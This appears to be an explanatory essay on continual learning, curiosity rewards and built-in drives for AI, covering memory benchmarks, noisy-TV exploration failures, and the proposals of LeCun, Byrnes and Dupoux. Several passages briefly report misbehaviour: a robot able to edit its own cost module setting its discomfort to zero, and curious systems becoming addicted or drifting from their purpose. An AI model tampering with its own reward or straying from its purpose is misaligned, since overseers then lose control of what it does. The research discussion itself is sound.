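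In the database sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar collection of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices for electronics are in cents while other prices are in dollars. For each question the agent may make 15 exploratory queries, and its reward is the fraction of those queries it doesn't use. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. This is similar to Marsh changing its filing rule in April.

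The researchers run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every task. The gain is

gain = (*S* − *F*) / (*M* − *F*),

where *S* is the average reward with experience, *F* is the average reward from fresh starts, and *M* is the highest average reward possible. A system that saves 40% of its queries when it starts fresh and 55% with experience has a gain of (55 − 40) / (100 − 40), or 25%. Dividing by the room for improvement lets the researchers average the results across all six sequences.

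The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The simplest form of memory kept the whole history in the context window. In the notepad condition, the model kept its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a "playbook" of lessons after each task. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are commercial agents that automatically condense long conversations. The table gives the average gain for the three models tested with more than one kind of memory.

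| Memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the window | 25.4% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Notepad | 18.2% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| Mem0 | – | 20.2% | – |
| ACE | – | 8.6% | – |
| Claude Code or Codex | 23.9% | 14.6% | – |

Every system gained something from experience with its weights frozen, which supports Brockman. But even the best captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement. (The maximum is a ceiling set by the scoring, so a person might not reach it either.)

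Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems, but their results are mixed. Mem0 matched the whole history for GPT-5.4. The notepad did slightly better than the whole history for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though within the margin of error, and clearly worse for Sonnet and GPT-5.4. Those last two results count against Brockman's view that a scratchpad can make up for a shorter window. They also fit Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, where its best score was 37 points lower when it had to rely on visible notes instead of its preserved reasoning.

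The notepad's one advantage was in carrying over older lessons. The researchers measured the gain on the first task after a change of conditions, when an agent can use only older lessons, separately from the gain on the tasks that followed. Sonnet with a notepad carried over the most from earlier conditions, while the whole history and Claude Code were better at adapting to new ones. GPT-5.4 with the whole history carried over almost nothing. The notepad may be the better choice for a rule that stays the same from January to June.

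In the database sequence, agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback that their answers were wrong. Memory systems also stored conclusions that were too general or no longer true. In the disease sequence, experts judged the hidden structure learnable, but no system found it, and coincidental patterns appeared to have misled the agents. Some results were much better, with Claude Code achieving gains of 65.1% in predicting sales and 43.6% in the database sequence.

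These results can't settle the dispute on their own. Asawa and colleagues did not test any system that updates its weights, so they show that external memory falls short, but not that changing the weights would do better. The sequences contain only tens of tasks, while six months of a law firm's correspondence might not fit in any context window. The models tested are also older than Astra.

*MetaClaw* (2026) describes a test closer to office work, with 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays and rules that change through user feedback. In the first 30 days, however, each question comes with the result of the previous one as a correction, a reminder that the assistant in June does not get.

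### Whether notes hide a missing ability

Hendrycks and colleagues would test an assistant on almost exactly this example. Their test of memory storage includes "personalization adherence", the ability to connect a correction with a particular context and apply it consistently over time, without a reminder. They worry that substitutes such as long context windows and retrieval can mask a missing ability. An assistant that passes by searching a database may seem able to form memories when it can't, and may then fail at work that depends on memory in ways a search can't replace.

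The functional reply is that a system has an ability if it reliably does what that ability is for. People also rely on diaries and filing cabinets, and they don't consider a lawyer less competent for looking up a client's preferences.

Both sides have a point, because they are testing for different purposes. It makes sense to test a model without its notes when examining the parts of a mind, and with them when judging the model's work, just as an optician checks a patient's eyes without her glasses but a driving examiner lets her wear them. The masking objection matters to an employer only if notes fail where real memory would not, and experiments can check for this by changing a rule or adding a similar client.

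Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* that written notes cannot replace learning in the weights. They say retrieval can generalize only by similarity to stored cases, whereas memory in the weights can apply an abstract rule to a case unlike any before. This underrates notes, which can contain rules as well as cases. A note that says "File by date of signature" applies to contracts the model has never seen, and the frozen model already knows what a signature is. The search still has to find the note, though, and it may not if the new case looks nothing like the one that prompted the note.

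Written notes are a poorer substitute for learning in the weights when the model lacks the concepts the notes would use. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical model with a textbook in its context window on a subject entirely new to it. The model produces each token in a single pass through its network, and since the weights never change, every pass processes the textbook "with fresh eyes". Adding notes doesn't help if the model can't understand them either.

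The argument that notes cannot replace learning in the weights is too pessimistic about subjects that can be broken down into familiar steps, because the model can write down one intermediate conclusion and use it to reach the next. Astra learned unfamiliar games this way. The argument is more persuasive for fields in which each idea builds on many others. A student of such a field eventually thinks in the new terms without translating them, but a model with frozen weights would have to work through its written explanations again whenever it needed them. This would often be a problem in original research, though not in filing contracts.

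## Curiosity as a drive to keep learning

A system that can store new knowledge, whether in its weights or in notes, still needs something to determine what it learns. At present, people mostly make that choice, with engineers selecting the training data and users supplying the tasks. Humans, though, also learn a great deal that nobody assigns them. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* compares a student who does his mathematics homework because it interests him, and so is intrinsically motivated, with a classmate who does it for the grade. In a machine, intrinsic motivation is reward that the system generates itself from exploring or learning, regardless of the external task.

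### Rewarding exploration

Reinforcement learning works badly when rewards are rare. A robot that starts with random movements and earns a reward only at the exit of a large maze may wander for a very long time with nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore add a second reward for exploring. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total as

*r* = *r*ₑ + *β* *r*ᵢ,

where *r*ₑ is the outside (extrinsic) reward from the task, *r*ᵢ is the intrinsic reward, and the weight *β* sets how much exploring counts.

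One choice for *r*ᵢ is prediction error. The agent has a model that predicts its next observation from its current observation and action. The larger the error, the larger the reward, so training steers the agent towards things it can't yet predict. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, traces this version to his own 1990 work.

Another choice is to reward novelty. If an environment has a limited number of distinct situations, a program can count the agent's visits to each one and give a reward of 1/√*n* for the *n*th visit. The reward is 1 for the first visit, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. Counting stops being useful when the agent sees through a camera, because it almost never receives exactly the same image twice. Researchers then have to estimate how similar an observation is to earlier ones.

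The remaining version rewards learning progress, meaning the fall in prediction error rather than the error itself. Schmidhuber introduced it in 1991, reasoning that a growing infant gets bored by what it already understands and by what it can't understand at all. *What is Intrinsic Motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2007) includes it in a classification of computational motives. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner also built it into a system called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, which *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007) describes as a way to draw a machine towards new situations.

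### The noisy television

Suppose an agent can look at either a puzzle or a television showing random static. The agent learns something on each visit to the puzzle, so its prediction error there falls steadily. Random static is impossible to predict, so its error on the television stays at 0.5. In the table, progress is how much a visit reduces the error on the next one.

| Visit | Error, puzzle | Error, static | Progress, puzzle | Progress, static |
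|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error visits the puzzle twice, then switches to the television static, because a third visit would earn 0.4 and the static earns 0.5. It stays with the static, leaving the puzzle half solved. An agent rewarded for learning progress earns 0.2 per visit to the puzzle until it has nothing left to learn, and never earns anything from the static.

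Changing *β* doesn't fully fix the version that rewards error. Suppose the agent can also do work that gives a reward of 0.3 per visit. With *β* at 1, it abandons the work for the static, which gives 0.5 per visit indefinitely. With *β* at 0.5, the static gives only 0.25, so the agent returns to work, but it leaves the puzzle half-solved because the puzzle now gives 0.2, less than the work gives. An agent rewarded for progress, with *β* at 2, would get 0.4 per visit from the puzzle, solve it in four visits and then return to work.

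The same trap exists outside the laboratory. A bookkeeping system rewarded for its prediction errors might spend its time watching minute-by-minute exchange rates, even though it could hardly predict them and would learn almost nothing from them about the firm's accounts.

An agent can also learn where to expect progress. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains noise. The agent only has to learn to open the next red box, even though it has never seen what is inside.

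Progress is harder to measure than it appears in the table. The error on real static might be 0.53 on one visit and 0.47 on the next, which looks like progress of 0.06 although the agent has learned nothing. To address this, Hou and colleagues train a second network to predict the error that the previous version of the agent's model would typically make in a given situation. The reward is that expected error minus the current model's actual error, with both on a logarithmic scale. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that using an expected error keeps the reward consistent with how much the model has learned, whereas comparing single errors can give a negative reward for useful experience.

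A student who opens an advanced textbook too early makes no progress and gives up. A machine rewarded for progress would do the same, even if its progress were measured perfectly. It would need some reason to try the book again after it had learned the basics.

### Random network distillation and *Montezuma's Revenge*

For years the standard test of machine exploration was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player searches a maze of rooms for keys and treasure while avoiding deadly obstacles. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reported the first method that beat the average human score without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal data.

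Burda and colleagues' method uses two networks that both receive the current screen. The target network, whose random weights never change, turns the screen into a list of numbers. The predictor network is trained on the screens the agent has seen to produce the same numbers. Its predictions become accurate for familiar screens but stay inaccurate for unfamiliar ones, so the squared difference between the two outputs can serve as a novelty bonus. The target's numbers have no meaning, but they are always the same for the same screen, so the researchers expected the method to avoid the noisy-television problem.

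On six games with rare rewards, they compared it with an agent that had no bonus and with one rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen.

| Game | No bonus | Next-screen error | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
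| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The bonus made a large difference in three games and little or none in the others. The low score for next-screen error in *Montezuma's Revenge* is a naturally occurring case of the noisy-television problem. The researchers made the game randomly repeat some actions to stop agents from memorizing a fixed sequence of moves. An agent at a doorway therefore couldn't predict which room it would be in next, and it went back and forth between two rooms.

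In another experiment, the researchers hid the game's score, leaving the agent with only its novelty bonus. It still found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and 21 in one run. It also picked up points by accident, since getting into new rooms requires keys. But once it had learned what an object did, it had no reason to keep using the object, so its scores were not consistently high.

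The method did not help with long-range planning. The level has six doors but only four keys, and finishing it requires opening the two final doors. The agent must therefore leave two easy doors shut, although opening them would earn points at once, and it rarely stumbled on this strategy. Most runs also used 1.97 billion frames of play, which is more than a year at the console's 60 frames a second. People learn the game in far less time, presumably because they already know what keys and skulls are.

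### Tests with real distractions

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), researchers put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an extra action to change the channel. Two agents rewarded for prediction error learned to reach the goal far more slowly than they did without the television, although some eventually reached it consistently.

Random network distillation can also be distracted by random noise. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) describes a maze in which the agent can choose to watch television at any moment. The method gave its highest bonus for watching static, probably because every screen of static is new to the predictor. A modified version of the method did moderately better than an agent with no curiosity bonus, which had no reason to watch television. None of the other curious agents beat that agent.

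Hou and colleagues tested their learning-progress method in several environments. In one, the agent drives an underpowered car in a valley. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent reached. In the noisy version, the agent has an extra control that freezes the car and replaces what the agent sees with random numbers. The table shows the share of cells that some of the methods reached.

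| Method | What earns the bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | Fall in prediction error | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble | Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Episodic novelty | Distance from situations already seen | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Random network distillation | Unfamiliar observations | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Inverse dynamics features | Error in predicting what the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

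Rewarding progress made the agent explore somewhat less when nothing distracted it, but protected it well from distractions. Its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is uncertain because each figure is an average of only five runs and the progress agent's results varied by about 15 points. In a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable positions, the progress agent reached an average of about 1,348 across quiet and noisy conditions, a modest 7.6% more than the next best method.

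All of these agents began with no knowledge of the world and moved around in small simulations. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) note in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that applications of intrinsic reward to robots remain limited. The experiments show that a designer can build in something that works like curiosity, and that the exact formula matters a great deal. We can't infer from them how much such a drive would add to a model already trained on much of the internet.

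### Agents that set their own goals

An agent can earn intrinsic reward for competence, its ability to bring about a chosen result, as well as for seeing something new. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements* describes algorithms that estimate an agent's chance of reaching a goal and produce high motivation either when that chance is low or while it is rising.

The choice between these rules raises the noisy-television problem again. A robot rewarded for attempting goals it was unlikely to reach would keep trying to walk through a wall. If it were rewarded for increases in its chance of success, it would earn a reward of 0.2 when its success rate at stacking two blocks rose from 10% to 30%, and nothing for goals it always or never reached.

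A curious system still needs a source of goals. Between 1997 and 2002, Schmidhuber built a system in which two competing modules invented tasks for each other. Either module could propose an experiment, in the form of a small program, and bet on its outcome. If the other module predicted a different outcome, the system ran the program, and the loser transferred intrinsic reward to the winner. Because both modules learned from their losses, each had to keep finding new experiments whose results it could predict and the other could not. Schmidhuber reports that the system learned increasingly complex skills in stages, with and without external reward.

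In that work and his earlier experiments, intrinsic reward could also speed up the collection of outside reward, but he acknowledges that one can always design an environment in which curiosity hurts performance. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* shows how the two kinds of reward can agree or conflict. An agent rewarded only for curiosity got through more than 11 levels of a *Mario* game, where moving forward also reveals new things. When curious agents controlled both sides in *Pong*, they produced long rallies, although a player trying to win would try to end each rally.

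Amiri Golilarz, Penchala and Rahimi (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, claim that current AI systems cannot generate, adjust or abandon goals, and that their goals exist only as prompts, reward functions or task specifications. This is too strong for intermediate goals. Astra wrote a route-finder for a maze and then a program to check its own predictions, though nobody had asked it for either. The claim is more plausible for the overall goal, since the harness had given Astra a game to play.

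### Systems A, B and M

Dupoux and colleagues argue that the trouble with current AI lies in how it learns, not in how much it knows. A toddler with a new toy may play with it at random, copy another child, follow a parent's instructions or imagine what else the toy could do, and switches among these without help. In AI development, people do the switching. Engineers collect the data, decide the order of training stages and check the results, and the released model then learns "essentially *nothing*". (This ignores what a model picks up within a conversation, though the researchers mention methods for adapting models in use and consider them minor variations on a rigid system.)

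Their proposed architecture would bring the engineers' work inside the machine. It has three learning and control systems and a memory of past episodes.

**System A** learns from observation by predicting missing or future parts of its input, as a language model does in pretraining. It handles large amounts of data well and discovers abstract categories, but it cannot determine what data would be useful next and is poor at telling causes from correlations.

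**System B** learns by acting, as in reinforcement learning. It can find new solutions and observe the effects of its actions, but it needs a very large number of attempts and a well-specified reward.

System A and System B each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A can give System B a simplified description of the world, a model for planning ahead, and an intrinsic reward based on prediction error or uncertainty. System B can collect better data for System A, for example by turning the head to look at whatever is hard to predict.

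**System M**, for meta-control, controls when, how and from what the machine learns. It receives a small set of signals about the machine's state and opens or closes the connections between the other parts, but does not process images or movements itself. Some signals concern knowledge, such as uncertainty, novelty, prediction error and learning gain. Others come from built-in detectors for important situations, such as another person's direct gaze, or from the body, such as energy level and pain.

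In response, System M can choose which input to learn from, raise or lower the strength of learning, or change the mode of operation. During sleep, for instance, it would shut off the senses and muscles and send stored episodes to Systems A and B for further training. When it detected that someone was teaching, it could direct the demonstration to System A and make a single example count heavily.

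In the bookkeeping example, System M might detect a high prediction error when an invoice arrived in an unfamiliar format, without anyone telling it that it had something to learn. It could send similar invoices from memory to System A and continue as long as the error fell. If the error did not fall, it could have System B ask the owner, then store the answer and return to ordinary work.

Dupoux and colleagues propose that System M's rules should stay fixed for the machine's whole life, as if evolution had set them. They concede that this may seem extreme, since people learn new ways of learning at school, but they think a fixed controller could also support learning through instruction. The machine's drive to learn would then be innate, though almost all its knowledge would come from experience.

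Finding good rules would take an enormous amount of computation. The researchers suggest searching with two loops. In the inner loop, a simulated machine lives and learns under a given System M. In the outer loop, a program scores the whole life and adjusts the starting design for the next generation. Each life gives the outer loop only one data point. The researchers expect the search to need millions of lives, each with millions of learning examples, or at least a trillion examples in total.

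Dupoux and colleagues describe the architecture as a conceptual sketch and think fully autonomous learning across many subjects is "probably decades away". They support the design mainly with studies of animals and children and with separate AI methods that resemble parts of System M. This evidence makes a good case that animals have such a controller, but it doesn't show that a machine with the same abilities must have one.

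### Whether a general system needs curiosity

There is far more that a system could learn than it has time for, and much of it would be useless. Supporters of built-in curiosity argue that a system with no internal way to choose will learn only what people select for it. Amiri Golilarz and colleagues call for uncertainty, novelty and prediction error to act as internal drives, so that machines seek out tasks as well as respond to them. *Curiosity‐based learning in infants* describes intrinsic motivation as likely to be key to building autonomously intelligent systems.

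If "autonomous" means that the system chooses what to learn, then it needs a drive like curiosity almost by definition. But a system might match human performance without one, since there are at least three other ways to get a machine to explore.

Ordinary reward can teach curiosity. If engineers train a model on thousands of unfamiliar games and reward it only for winning, training will also strengthen whatever exploration helped it win. This fails when rewards are too rare to learn from. In the 2018 results, the agent without a bonus beat the average human at *Gravitar* but scored zero at *Venture*, where random play hardly ever produces a reward. A language model has an advantage because it has already learned from its training text that keys open doors, so it can try sensible things first.

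People can also ask for exploration in a prompt, such as "Before you file this, find out what you don't know about the client." This takes almost no effort, but it works only if the model can recognize the gap. Test results from 2026 are mixed. Astra explored unfamiliar games effectively in ARC-AGI-3, but agents exploring a database in Continual Learning Bench often kept their early mistaken beliefs. A controller that responded to persistent error might have helped, but so might better training or a better prompt.

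Finally, exploration can arise because information is useful for almost any goal. Suppose the bookkeeping system receives an invoice from a new supplier and assigns a 60% probability to a certain tax code being right. It gets a reward of 1 for each correct entry, and finding out the right code would take time that reduces its reward by 0.5.

| Number of invoices | Expected reward from guessing | Reward after finding out |
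|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 7.2 | 11.5 |

A system with only one invoice to process does better to guess the tax code than to look it up. With two or more, it would look up the code even if it had no interest in tax codes, provided it could remember the answer. So a system pursuing a long-term goal doesn't need a separate reward to learn things it can see a use for. But a system whose goal ends with each task would have no reason to investigate, even if its owner would benefit from the answer all year.

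The argument also depends on knowing in advance how the information might be useful. The system can estimate the value of a tax code, but nobody can estimate the value of playing with a magnet at the age of four. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements* suggests that evolution may have produced intrinsic motivation because it leads animals to acquire knowledge and skills that only later help them survive. Built-in curiosity should therefore matter most for a system that has to prepare for tasks no one can foresee, or do research where the useful question is unknown.

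Even there, a research director could choose the questions, or a company could train the model on whatever its customers' work showed it lacked. People have used both methods successfully for a long time. The available evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that general ability requires built-in curiosity. The claim that curiosity would make no difference is equally untested, because no one has compared two otherwise similar advanced models, one with such a drive and one without, over years of unassigned learning.

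Adding curiosity to current products would achieve little by itself. A released model with frozen weights would explore only in the ways it learned during training. A system rewarded for learning progress also has to be able to learn, or its reward soon falls to zero.

A curious system would also be harder to manage. Once Burda and colleagues' agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because it had rarely experienced such danger. Dupoux and colleagues warn that machines driven by internal signals could develop something like addiction, and that giving a system more freedom to explore makes it harder to guarantee that it will keep to its intended purpose. A firm that wants its invoices filed may reasonably prefer a system that investigates only when the work requires it.

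## Built-in needs, values and emotions

A curious system would still need a reason to do anything besides learn. Several researchers think a general system must start with things it cares about, as a baby starts with hunger and pain. For a machine, "caring" can mean that a built-in signal ranks some outcomes above others and moves the machine to bring about the higher-ranked ones. These proposals don't depend on whether the machine also feels anything.

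### Reward from bodily need

Most reinforcement learning takes its rewards as given. If a programmer awards a simulated animal 30 points for every meal, it will learn to eat as long as there is food. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* notes that most reinforcement learning theories explain neither where an animal's basic rewards come from nor how their value changes with the state of its body.

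Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive the reward from the needs themselves. They start from homeostasis, the regulation that keeps a quantity such as body temperature close to a target, or set point. The psychologist Clark Hull had proposed in 1943 that animals act to reduce their drive, which *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) defines as a measure of how far the internal state is from its set point. If *D*ₜ is the drive at time *t*, the reward, as *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) writes it, is

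*r*ₜ₊₁ = *β*(*D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁),

where *β* is a positive number that sets the scale. Suppose an animal's energy has a set point of 100, a meal adds 30 units and *β* is 1.

| Energy before | Drive before | Energy after | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 90 | 10 | +30 |
| 80 | 20 | 110 | 10 | +10 |
| 85 | 15 | 115 | 15 | 0 |
| 95 | 5 | 125 | 25 | −20 |

The same meal is worth 30 to a hungry animal and −20 to one that is nearly full.

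The formula also works for several needs at once. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* explains that Keramati and Gutkin treat each regulated quantity as one dimension of a space, and the drive as the distance from the animal's current position to the set point. An animal that is 30 units short of energy and 40 short of water has a drive of √(30² + 40²), or 50. Drinking its fill would reduce the drive to 30, a reward of 20, while eating its fill would reduce it to 40, a reward of 10. The animal therefore gets more reward by drinking first, without needing a separate rule about priorities.

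Keramati and Gutkin proved that seeking these rewards is equivalent to keeping the body stable. The proof depends on discounting, which makes a reward *k* steps in the future worth *γ*ᵏ times as much as one now, where *γ* is slightly less than 1. With *β* at 1, adding up all the discounted rewards gives

*D*₀ − (1 − *γ*)(*D*₁ + *γD*₂ + *γ*²*D*₃ + …).

The animal can't change its starting drive, *D*₀, so it can raise the total only by keeping its later drives small. It also can't gain by starving itself to make the next meal more rewarding. If it lets its energy fall from 100 to 60, it loses 40 points, and a meal that restores the energy one step later adds 40, which is discounted to 36 if *γ* is 0.9.

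A designer fixes the animal's set points, and the animal learns everything else, such as where to find food. But a designer could also give a bookkeeping system a set point of zero unfiled invoices. The mathematics would be the same, so it can't be used to tell a need from an assigned task.

### LeCun's intrinsic cost

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a more elaborate set of built-in motives in 2022. Wollowski (2024), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, quotes his aim of building machines "whose behavior is driven by intrinsic objectives" rather than by external supervision or rewards.

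Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a design with six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts what would follow from different actions, and an actor proposes those actions. A short-term memory keeps track of states and costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules for the task. The remaining module, the cost module, produces a single number for the agent's discomfort. It has two parts:

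- The **intrinsic cost** measures immediate discomfort, such as damage or wasted energy. Engineers fix it in advance, and training never changes it.
- The **critic** learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost.

The actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest estimated long-run cost. Suppose a delivery robot with a low battery has one more parcel to deliver. Delivering it first has an immediate cost of 2, but the critic predicts a further cost of 20 because the robot will probably run out of power in the street. Recharging first has an immediate cost of 5 because the parcel will be late, but the critic predicts a further cost of only 3. The robot recharges first because the total cost is 8 instead of 22.

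LeCun suggests many ingredients for the intrinsic cost, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes collects them in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. A robot could have the equivalent of pain when a force overloads its joints, and of hunger when its battery runs low. It could find standing up pleasant, which would help it learn to walk. It could also enjoy new situations, human company and praise, and dislike seeing people in pain. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost module to be unchangeable so that the robot's behaviour doesn't drift. A robot that could edit the module might set its discomfort to zero and do nothing more.

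In LeCun's view, such machines will "inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions". The intrinsic cost would correspond to pain and pleasure, and the critic's predictions to fear and elation. The robot in the example would be acting on something like fear of a flat battery. These equivalents follow from the design, but that does not show that a general system must have this design. LeCun never specified the formula for the intrinsic cost, so nobody can yet test whether it would produce the behaviour he wants.

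### Emotions as a value function

Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder, suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that human emotions might act as a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the outcome is known.

In reinforcement learning, the value *V*(*s*) of a situation *s* is the total future reward that the agent expects from there. When the agent moves to a new situation *s*′ and receives a reward *r*, it can compare what it now expects with what it expected before:

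*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*).

Suppose a system will receive a reward of 1 for proving a theorem and estimates that its current approach has a 60% chance of success. After an hour it finds a flaw and lowers its estimate to 10%. It has received no reward yet, so with *γ* at 1, *δ* is 0.1 − 0.6, or −0.5. The system receives this negative signal immediately, whereas one without a value function might work for another month before learning that the approach had failed. A person in the same position would feel disappointed and try something else.

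Sutskever supported his suggestion with the case of a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. This is good evidence that people rely on emotion to make decisions, though a single patient may have lost other abilities too. It is weaker evidence about machines, because a language model can make simple choices like this in seconds.

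A value function also can't be the source of a system's values, because it predicts a reward that something else has to define, just as LeCun's critic predicts the intrinsic cost. A bookkeeping system rewarded for correct entries would learn to estimate its chances of making them, and it would gain no other values as a result. Engineers have long trained value functions for game-playing programs whose goal came entirely from the rules of the game. A system that works on one problem for months may well need some way to judge its progress, but that is a much weaker requirement than built-in values.

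### A steering system and a learning system

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, which he last revised in January 2026, Byrnes begins his own account of where values come from by dividing the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, learns from scratch, meaning its outputs are useless at birth and improve with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds evolved rules encoded in the genome, such as "when I'm cold, get goosebumps". Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* similarly describes the steering part as relatively static.

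The steering subsystem controls what the rest of the brain learns, largely by sending it rewards. Byrnes uses this to explain how similar learning machinery can produce a squirrel that buries nuts and a human who seeks social status. Similarly, the same machine learning algorithm can master chess or Go depending on the reward.

The two parts even need separate senses. A mouse has an inborn circuit that makes it run when a dark shape expands overhead, because the shape may be a bird. The genome can't connect this reflex to the visual cortex, because which cells come to represent birds there depends on what the mouse sees during its life, so the brainstem has its own crude detector. For the same reason, the steering subsystem has no direct access to concepts such as debt or popularity. A wish to get out of debt comes from both innate drives and learned knowledge.

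Byrnes thinks general intelligence probably requires an innate drive for curiosity early in training, and perhaps another drive that directs attention to people, language and technology. Without the second drive, a curious machine might spend its time finding ever deeper patterns in clouds. He does not think general intelligence requires kindness, guilt or a sense of fairness, because high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of the usual social instincts and still understand the world.

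The sociopaths are convincing evidence for this, but they still have hunger, pain and curiosity, so they can't show whether a mind could manage with no innate drives. For current AI, pretraining is a more telling comparison. Engineers choose an enormous amount of human writing to train a language model, so nothing in the model has to direct its attention to people rather than clouds. Byrnes's argument applies to a machine that has to choose what to pay attention to from the beginning, as an infant does.

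### The "Artificial Id" experiment

If a drive could evolve, a designer might not have to specify it. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes pairing a language model with a separate component that decides whether to continue, stop or change what the system is doing. This component is called the "id", and the language model, which works out how to carry out the id's decisions, is called the "ego". The names are borrowed from Freud but describe only the division of labour.

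The experiment tested a very simple id without a language model. A simulated body moves around a virtual Petri dish that contains food. It is steered partly by a controller with 20 adjustable numbers and partly by a weak automatic push towards the food's estimated location. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down 20 times more slowly near the food. When a controller expires, a mutated copy of a surviving one takes over the same body. Controllers that stay near food therefore leave more descendants, though none receives a reward or an instruction to look for food.

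In the first version, the controllers evolved to push backwards almost constantly, which stopped the body from turning and, together with the automatic push, held it just inside the feeding area. Shkolnikov had expected them to use their senses, and a controller he built by hand to do so performed better. He then made the estimate of the food's location out of date, so that a constant push would work less well, and the controllers learned to use their sense of the food's direction. In another test, he moved the food to a different source halfway through the run. The table shows the share of time spent near food in each of three runs.

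| Condition | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated estimate of the food's location | 68.4% | 74.0% | 85.6% |
| Food moved, controllers still evolving | 80.2% | 54.0% | 71.5% |
| Food moved, evolution stopped | 43.3% | 17.3% | 19.8% |

With the outdated estimate, the best constant push scored 40.5% and the hand-built controller 67.4%. Shkolnikov also reversed the sensor the controllers used to detect whether food was to the left or right. Populations that had stopped evolving then spent less than 1% of their time near food, while those that kept evolving recovered to above 40.5% in all three runs.

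The experiment shows that useful goal-seeking behaviour can arise in a component far too simple to reason. But the goal itself may have come from the experiment's design. Shkolnikov acknowledges that survival acts as a measure of fitness for the population, and he decided that food would prolong life. If he had made an empty corner prolong life instead, the controllers would presumably have evolved to stay there.

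He also acknowledges that the experiment never connected the drive to a language model or gave it tools, and that it did not examine whether a drive would persist from one task to the next. The experiment does not show planning, conscious goals or self-preservation by any single controller. It had only three independent runs per condition, too few to compare methods of adaptation reliably. Whether such a drive would improve an AI assistant remains unknown.

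### The argument from living things

Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, make the broadest case for starting with needs. They argue that living things are autonomous from the outset. Even a bacterium has to find nutrients and keep itself intact without anyone supplying data or goals. Early nervous systems evolved to satisfy basic needs, and more advanced thinking later built on them. AI developers work in the opposite order, building abilities first and treating autonomy as something to add. Pezzulo and Levin consider autonomy "fundamental, not optional", and say engineers can't easily add it later.

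The biology is sound, but it explains why organisms need to look after themselves better than it explains why an intelligent system would need to. An animal that did not seek food would die before it could learn much, whereas a language model continues to exist because people pay for its electricity and replace its broken hardware. Pezzulo and Levin concede that autonomy is a precondition for everything else in organisms, "but not necessarily in artificial systems".

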